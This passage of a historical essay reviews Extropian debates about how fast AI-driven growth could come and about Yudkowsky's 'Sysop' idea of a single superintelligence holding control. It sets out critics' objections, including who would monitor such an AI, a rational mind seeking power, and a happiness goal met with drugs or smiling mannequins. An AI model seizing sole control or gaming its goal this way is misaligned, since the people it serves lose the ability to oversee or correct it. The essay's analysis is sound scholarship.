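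The preferred model also fits the dates poorly. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996. In March 2000, Finney doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years, because the stock market had taken about 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. Hanson replied that the economy was only halfway through the transition to industry, so it was growing at about half its eventual speed. But the model put the halfway point at around 2020, and the world economy still grows far more slowly than the roughly 11% a year that a doubling time of 6.3 years requires.

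Past jumps don't explain why there should be another, so Hanson looked for an explanation in machines that could do human work. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) reported on 30 September that with such machines growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". The change need not look dramatic at first. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes computers that initially take only the few jobs they do much better than people, and raise wages by making the remaining workers more productive. Eventually they take most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. By September 2000, Hanson (2000), in *The Next Really Big Enourmous Thing*, was offering economists a talk that combined the historical pattern with a model of cheap robots.

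Hanson developed the talk into an essay, which Finney forwarded to the Extropians' list in October 2004. In *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Finney (2004) noted that the essay seemed to contradict the June 1998 paper. If the economy takes so long to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, he asked, how could uploads (human minds copied into computers) or some other computer technology suddenly push it into a new growth mode?

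Hanson pointed out in the essay that about 70% of world income pays for human labour, and only a small fraction for land and energy. Cheaper energy or space colonies would therefore make little difference, but machines that could do almost every human task would improve almost every investment, as the June paper required. Manufacturers could also make these machines as fast as the economy needed them, so slow human population growth would no longer limit economic growth.

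This explains how a jump could happen, but not how quickly. If labour became nearly free, land, energy and raw materials would make up a much larger part of costs, and by the June paper's reasoning they would be the next bottlenecks. Hanson didn't work out how long it would take to get past them. He based his timetable on history, supposing the change would be as gradual as the one from farming to industry. In his example, the world economy grows by 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

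That would be an astonishing five years, but it would still be a soft takeoff, happening across the whole world economy. Hanson had made the same distinction on the Extropians list as early as 1996, when he argued that good ideas are plentiful and that most of the expense lies in trying them out. He wrote that uploads and AIs would bring a faster growth rate, but not "a flash of super-accelerating growth". His estimate of the eventual rate later rose enormously, while his view of how it would come about changed much less.

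### More's Surge

Max More had a similar objection, but based it on his sense of how companies work. In his 1998 commentary he supposed, for the sake of argument, that a mind far beyond human intelligence appeared suddenly. To do anything, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. Unless robotics and full-blown nanotechnology already existed, it would also have to wait for physical changes. He thought computer scientists found it easier than economists to believe in overnight transformation.

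He didn't think the effect would be small, but its size would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. One or a few would not speed up the economy much. If superintelligence came from a closer union of people and machines, which he thought most likely, it could spread quickly and speed up the economy much more. He called the result a "Surge", meaning rapid but continuous acceleration.

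More's evidence was the history of computers in business. Companies had used them for decades, yet productivity had apparently begun to improve only in the last few years, as managers redesigned their operations around the machines. This is good evidence about tools that people must reorganise their work to use. A superintelligence might do the reorganising itself, or start new companies with no old habits to change, which could make the delay much shorter, but it would still have to deal with customers, regulators and construction times.

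Vinge answered More by pointing back to his analogy with fast simulations. His reply to the novelist Gregory Benford was more relevant. Benford had argued that superhumans would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power, but Vinge expected the superhumans to have their own infrastructure soon. He also thought new technologies would be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. If so, More's slow partners would matter only at the beginning. Vinge didn't say how long that period would last, and More had already made an exception for a world with advanced robotics.

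Finney suggested that economic growth might be the wrong thing to measure, because laboratories could produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would race ahead while others hung back, and he called the strain between them "social shear". Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the speed at which people could absorb change had long limited growth. Hanson was right about the economy, but some inventions, such as a new weapon, could change the world without a long period of adoption, and growth figures would not predict them.

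### The dialogue with Kurzweil

More returned to the Surge in 2002, in an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast technology by extending exponential trends. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More separated three senses of the word:

- a "prediction horizon", beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future;
- a runaway AI, which reaches superintelligence immediately after human level and leaves people behind;
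- a surge, in which technology transforms the human condition rapidly but not discontinuously.

He expected the surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He also worried that talk of a sudden Singularity encouraged a belief in a "Future Rapture". He already knew of people who hoped to live for centuries but didn't exercise or eat well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He called people who waited for the Singularity to save them "Passive Singularitarians". Kurzweil also disliked this attitude, though he suggested that the human longing for salvation might exist to anticipate the Singularity.

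Kurzweil thought a small change in the equations could turn exponential growth into growth that becomes infinite at a definite date, much as in Ord's standard cases. Growth stays exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but becomes infinite if computing power rises with the square of knowledge. He had worked through such cases with Hans Moravec, and thought machines would reach human-level intelligence before 2030 even in the conservative ones.

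Max More found the trends persuasive but doubted that they covered everything that mattered. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had each taken decades to have widespread effects. In his work with businesses, he had often seen good software fail because nobody had changed the staff's incentives or habits. He thought the slower parts of society would hold back the faster ones, perhaps by two years or by twenty, and admitted that he could not model this.

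Kurzweil answered that people adopt each new technology faster than the last, and that companies unable to change would lose out to those that could. He compared resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. Some farmers still ploughed with oxen, he said, but they hadn't slowed down Intel. That was true, but More was asking when better chips would change the rest of society. Hanson had already noted in 1998 that faster computers had done little for economic growth, as the theory of bottlenecks would predict.

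Kurzweil reckoned that his forecasts and More's were only about five years apart. He expected that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it was human. He put the Singularity at about 2045, because he thought the other technologies would take longer to mature.

### Productivity in the 2020s

More returned to the subject in 2025 in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, publishing *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. A reader of the August essay doubted that technological change was accelerating. According to the reader, American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, or about 2.1% and 1.7% a year. The reader overstated the slowdown by claiming that growth was always faster in the earlier of any two equal periods since 1950. Productivity growth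 sped up for about a decade after 1995, an improvement More had credited to computers.

A commenter under the essay, apparently More, agreed that recent decades gave little support for a smooth exponential. The commenter added that many believers instead expect a break in the trend, and that AI might bring faster growth, "but so far we have seen no sign".

Official figures since then look much the same. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of output per hour has lately grown about 2% a year. That is faster than the average of about 1.3% a year that the reader's figures give for 2005 to 2020, but no faster than the average for 1950 to 1985.

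Meanwhile, Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities shows that models have improved at an accelerating pace. So far, More has been right that abilities can advance faster than their economic effects. The writer James Pethokoukis takes a similar view of self-improving AI in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (2026). He thinks both the evidence for it and the bottlenecks are real.

These figures are evidence against the view that growth would rise smoothly with the abilities of AI. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because today's models still leave a large part of most jobs to people. Hanson's own model predicts only modest effects at this stage, since the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating the rest. In his 2004 example, the rise in growth during the first year of the jump is no bigger than an ordinary fluctuation, so the statistics might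 give little warning. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* covers the later stage, when AI can replace workers outright, and argues that this could lead to a new economic order and pace of change. It assumes that AI will reach that stage and does not estimate when.

Hanson's June 1998 model suggests that investment returns would be a better early sign of rapid growth than total output. Growth of 14% a year would require even the worst investments to return about 32%, and investors could then demand a return of about 16% from any ordinary business. If AI were about to transform the whole economy, returns should start to rise well outside the AI industry, in businesses such as farming, building and transport.

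## Should one AI be in control? Objections to the Sysop and early Friendly AI

The speed of change also affects who ends up in control. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, many companies and countries will share it, but an AI that becomes superintelligent days ahead of its rivals might be able to control everything. Between 2000 and 2002 Yudkowsky argued that control by a single AI could be the best outcome available. Some of his critics doubted that one AI could get so far ahead, while others thought it could and feared the result.

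By 2001, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 1998 he had put the Singularity ahead of humanity, but now he wanted to build an AI that would treat people well. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called this "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that helps people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He rejected unbreakable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought nobody could force a superintelligence to obey them. The AI would have to want to be Friendly. It would learn how its programmers reach moral judgements instead of copying their conclusions, so that it could correct their mistakes and give their opinions no special weight.

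### What the Sysop would do

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who controls what users can do on a computer system. Yudkowsky began with the claim that the first AI to improve itself beyond human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought, for instance, that an AI able to work out how proteins fold could design molecular machines and have existing laboratories make the parts. In his view, the builders could not avoid creating this power and could only influence what kind of mind would have it.

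He argued that people fear concentrated power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it. An artificial mind need not have that tendency, and it could control the physical world without giving anyone orders.

Yudkowsky also thought it would be worse for each new superintelligence to run its own society, like the communities of uploaded people, or "polises", in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most might be good, but sooner or later one would be aggressive. If attack were easier than defence, the aggressor would destroy everyone not protected by another superintelligence. If defence were easier, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of conscious beings in a "hell polis" that nobody outside could break into. He thought a single system underneath every society could prevent both.

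Yudkowsky expected people to hardly notice the Sysop. Someone could do anything with their own property, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Everyone alive could choose to upload and receive an equal share of the Solar System, or stay on Earth. Yudkowsky stressed that this was his guess about what a Friendly AI would choose, and that the AI, not its programmers, would decide. He thought that if no single entity could be trusted with power, a Friendly AI would recognise this and leave several independent civilisations in place.

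Running many separate risks is a serious problem, but building the Sysop is also a risk. Yudkowsky would replace the many risks with this one, which is safer only if the builders can make sure that the Sysop is good.

### Could one group get that far ahead?

Hanson doubted that any group could gain such a lead. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that futurists expect new technologies to be far more self-sufficient than anything in the modern economy. Goods now contain parts and materials from all over the world, and people are rich because different places specialise and trade. He suggested that futurists overlook this because human minds evolved in small tribes that produced nearly everything they needed.

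One of Hanson's examples was a "local singularity", in which a small group makes a sudden advance that helps it make more, until it can take over everything before anyone stops it. Hanson thought this required a technology with two unusual properties. The group must be able to keep improving it without waiting for progress elsewhere, and improving it must be enough to take over the world. He knew of no technology with both. Even chip designers keep up with increasingly hard problems partly because a richer world can pay for more work.

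He doubted that even nanotechnology would qualify. By his figures, manufacturing made up about 15% of the economy, and manufacturing equipment about 5%. Controlling individual atoms would directly make only the equipment cheap. A machine that made all manufacturing cheap would also need far better AI than anyone had.

Protein folding, the step Yudkowsky chose, has since provided a partial test. AI programs predicted the shapes of most known proteins in the early 2020s, but general-purpose nanotechnology has not followed. This fits Hanson's view that one advance is rarely enough, although a superintelligence would presumably also be better at the remaining steps.

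Hanson's argument about trade has a gap, because a group can gain a lead without cutting itself off. When Hanson reposted the essay during his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, a reader pointed out that a company like Google can take from the rest of the world while keeping its best tools private.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had considered a similar question in his commentary for the 1998 discussion. He asked what would make a technology "dominant", meaning that its first owner has practically unlimited power over everyone else. He thought it would have to meet several conditions:

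- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent others from developing the same technology or a competing one.
- The owner can detect their attempts.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups may strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, since the United States could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology were unlikely to meet them either, because earlier research, competing groups and prototypes would come first. He also thought a small group would lack the specialists to get far ahead in every field. The smallest group that could keep developing on its own was probably somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy.

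An AI that could do any specialist's work would remove this last obstacle, because its owners could copy it instead of hiring people. Competitors would still matter, unless the leading AI improved too fast for them to catch up.

In a discussion of nanotechnology on the Extropians list in September 1999, Hanson said he found it hard to take seriously the fear of a small laboratory taking over. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He replied that a sudden takeover would probably need at least a small country or a major corporation, and more likely a large country, but he made an exception for a small laboratory that already had AI able to do part of the design work. He also thought that even crude devices could conquer most countries if they could slip past security and cause small explosions in exactly the right places. A group could do that without producing more than the rest of the world, so Hanson's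 argument about trade does not rule it out.

### "Who monitors the Sysop?"

D. den Otter, another list member, accepted that a superintelligence could take over and so did not want to depend on one. Yudkowsky (2000) reopened an earlier argument with den Otter that March, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. Neither was a gradualist. Den Otter thought that nobody could stop progress and that advanced technology would probably kill everyone sooner or later. According to Yudkowsky's summary, they also agreed that an AI's motives were a "coinflip" and that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind.

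Den Otter wanted people to become superintelligent themselves by uploading. After tests on animals, a simple computer program would upload a whole group at once. The members might then leave in separate space capsules, or share one computer and either merge or fight each other.

"Who monitors the Sysop?" den Otter asked. A flaw in its design might turn it into almost anything, and the people under its control would be too weak to stop it. Den Otter argued that most people on the list would object strongly if a government proposed to give everyone a chip that corrected harmful behaviour, and did not see why greater intelligence should make the same arrangement acceptable. Den Otter also thought it was inconsistent for Yudkowsky to believe that only a superintelligence could discover what was truly right, yet want to build in a rule against harm from the start. Den Otter would accept a Sysop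 only as a temporary measure in a desperate emergency.

Yudkowsky answered that if a thousand people became superintelligent and fought, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning, while he gave a trusted Sysop a 30% chance of working. Replying to another critic, who signed as "sayke", he wrote that the Sysop was a powerful tool, not a competing agent, and that rejecting it as Big Brother meant sacrificing the whole planet to a mistaken instinct.

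The 0.1% figure is correct only if exactly one person survives and everyone has the same chance. A merger or a stalemate would raise it, and Yudkowsky did not show how he arrived at 30%. He was more persuasive about the order of events. He thought a seed AI with Sysop instructions was realistic before 2015, but uploading a thousand people was not. Nobody had done either by then, but AI has since advanced greatly, while uploading a human mind remains far off.

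Den Otter and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would threaten people by default. Den Otter argued that any fully rational mind that wanted to survive would try to control its surroundings as completely as possible. Yudkowsky replied that a mind whose goal was to help people would defeat its own purpose by destroying them. The two arguments are compatible. Den Otter had identified a reason to seek power that does not come from human evolution, so to make an AI safe, its builders would have to give it the right goal as well as remove human drives.

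### Is perfect enforcement wrong in itself?

In December 2001 Robert Bradbury told the Extropians list that, under a Sysop, people could develop only as fast as their "overlord(s)" allowed. Yudkowsky thought Bradbury was imagining the Sysop as a tribal chief, who grants some favours and refuses others. In a message to the writer Damien Broderick, he argued that a superintelligence with no wish to boss people around could be as reliable as a law of physics. But he had given up explaining this. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked", he told Bradbury, adding in capital letters that it had nothing to do with Friendly AI or the Singularity Institute.

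Readers had some excuse for connecting the Sysop scenario with Friendly AI. Six months earlier, he had called the scenario a likely result of Friendly AI. The undated *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0* also recommended Friendly AI, followed by the Sysop after the Singularity, as the best means of preventing disaster.

The next day, Jeff Bone criticised the idea on SL4, an email list about the Singularity and AI. Brian Atkins, the Institute's director, had written that the purpose of a Sysop was to create the most perfect universe that physics allowed. Bone doubted that everyone could agree on what that meant. He argued that safety always requires giving up some liberty, as the response to the 11 September attacks was showing, and that it might be dangerous to ask a superintelligence to provide safety. But unlike the gradualists, Bone wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible and thought it would unavoidably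 take over, and he considered the Institute's plan the best available.

Brian Atkins had also said that the Institute was not building a Sysop, and that an AI that stayed Friendly would not turn itself into something too risky. Bone had a point when he called the second claim tautological, and it does not explain how anyone would keep the AI Friendly.

Eugen Leitl objected to perfect enforcement whatever the rules were. In June 2002 he called a small group's AI a "despot proxy" and wrote that absolute control and absolute enforcement were "intrinsically evil". He also expected a fixed set of rules to cause stagnation. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between giving someone an error message when they point a gun and threatening them with life in prison, except that the error message works better and causes less fear and pain. But he called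 it "entirely evil" to change people's thoughts so that they could not even plan a crime.

But a person can break a law and accept the punishment, which matters when the law is wrong. Yudkowsky used the outlawing of slavery as an example of a rule worth enforcing perfectly. When slavery was legal, however, people broke the law to help slaves escape, and perfect enforcement would have stopped them. Yudkowsky's answer to the danger of bad rules was that a Friendly AI would keep improving its moral views and would recognise a good argument, including Leitl's. Even if so, people would have to rely entirely on the AI to notice its own mistakes.

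By this time Yudkowsky said he had stopped talking about the Sysop Scenario, and that it persisted only because of his older writings. He was right that it is separate from Friendly AI, since a Friendly AI need not be more powerful than its neighbours. But he still wanted to build an AI that could take sole control if necessary, so den Otter's question remained.

### Would slowing down help?

Of these critics, Samantha Atkins argued most directly for gradual change. In May 2001 she wrote that the fast route assumed "a lot of 'friggin magic'", because somebody would have to build a superintelligence and make it wise and Friendly. She warned that a mistake would be catastrophic. She preferred people to enhance themselves over time, which might preserve qualities such as compassion and would not let a few people impose the change on everyone. Later that day she called the Sysop "a little too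 pat and fraught with danger", though she admitted that hoping for a slower Singularity might be wishful thinking.

Yudkowsky replied that even if every Friendly AI agreed to wait, somebody would eventually create an unfriendly one that would not slow down. Brian Atkins added that 150,000 people died every day, so a great many would die during a ten-year delay. At that rate, the total would be about 550 million, or about 9% of the six billion people then alive. But even if a successful Singularity would have saved all of them, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by at least ten percentage points.

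Leitl also wanted researchers to run fewer experiments with self-improving AI, which he considered the most dangerous work, while people still depended on vulnerable bodies and a vulnerable environment. He had nothing against AI as such, and he thought nobody knew whether a hard takeoff would happen naturally. Yudkowsky answered that restrictions would slow universities and non-profit groups before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. He repeatedly asked Leitl for a concrete alternative, and Leitl said he had no specific scenario. Finney pointed out that both men assumed AI would soon make significant progress, for which he saw little evidence.

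*Creating Friendly AI* contains another argument against delay. As computers get faster, building an AI takes less skill, but making it Friendly does not. Each year of waiting would therefore let less capable people build a dangerous AI. This is a good argument against stopping Friendly AI research while computers keep improving, but a weaker one against slowing AI development itself, because researchers could use the extra time to learn how to make AI Friendly. Yudkowsky eventually changed his mind. He was calling for an international halt to superintelligence development by the time he debated More and Sandberg again, in an online meeting described in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

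### Hibbard's case for public regulation

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a more definite proposal for slowing dangerous projects. Hibbard (2003) argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that Yudkowsky had ignored politics. Individual researchers might have the important ideas, but corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and build their own values into them, such as profit or military power. The Institute's guidelines left words like "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a rich organisation could interpret them as it liked. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make these organisations protect everyone's interests.

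Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that regulators would choose rules that sounded reassuring but did not work, and that the most advanced projects would have the researchers best able to handle the problem. He later added that the greatest danger was an accident. He thought anyone who understood AI well enough to choose its values could give it fair ones, and that people fighting over the values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help.

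Hibbard proposed regulations for AI on 29 May 2003. Any learning machine faster than a set limit, which he suggested should be around 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. A government project would develop the most powerful AI, perhaps alongside licensed private projects with inspectors on their teams. Powerful chips would stop working in large groups without a certificate. Earlier that week, he had answered the worry that regulation would favour careless projects by arguing that illegal projects would have to hide their computers and staff.

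Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could satisfy this goal with drugs, or by filling the world with tiny smiling mannequins. Hibbard later replied that a superintelligence could surely tell people from dolls. This doesn't solve the problem, because an AI can know the difference and still pursue whatever its goal rewards. The limit is also outdated, since a single high-end AI chip can now exceed it. His enforcement plan was better, because it is much easier to find large groups of chips than to detect bad intentions.

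In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "collective volition", in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that these wishes might never converge. In that case the AI would decline to create a superintelligence, but nothing would stop other people from creating one. He also doubted that the Singularity Institute could build one before Google, Microsoft or the US military, and thought the government would take over its project if it did. Rich companies have since built the leading AI systems, as Hibbard expected.

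The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had explained much of this disagreement in May 2003, in a message that Hibbard quoted. Goertzel thought the key division was between people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. In a soft takeoff, governments and other researchers would have time to examine each system, so Hibbard's safeguards could work. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and a rapid Singularity, and he agreed that regulation would come too late if the Singularity arrived much sooner. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

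Disagreement about the speed of the Singularity explains most of the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. It explains much less of den Otter's and Bone's views. They accepted that a superintelligence might take over, but objected to letting it decide what was good for everyone.
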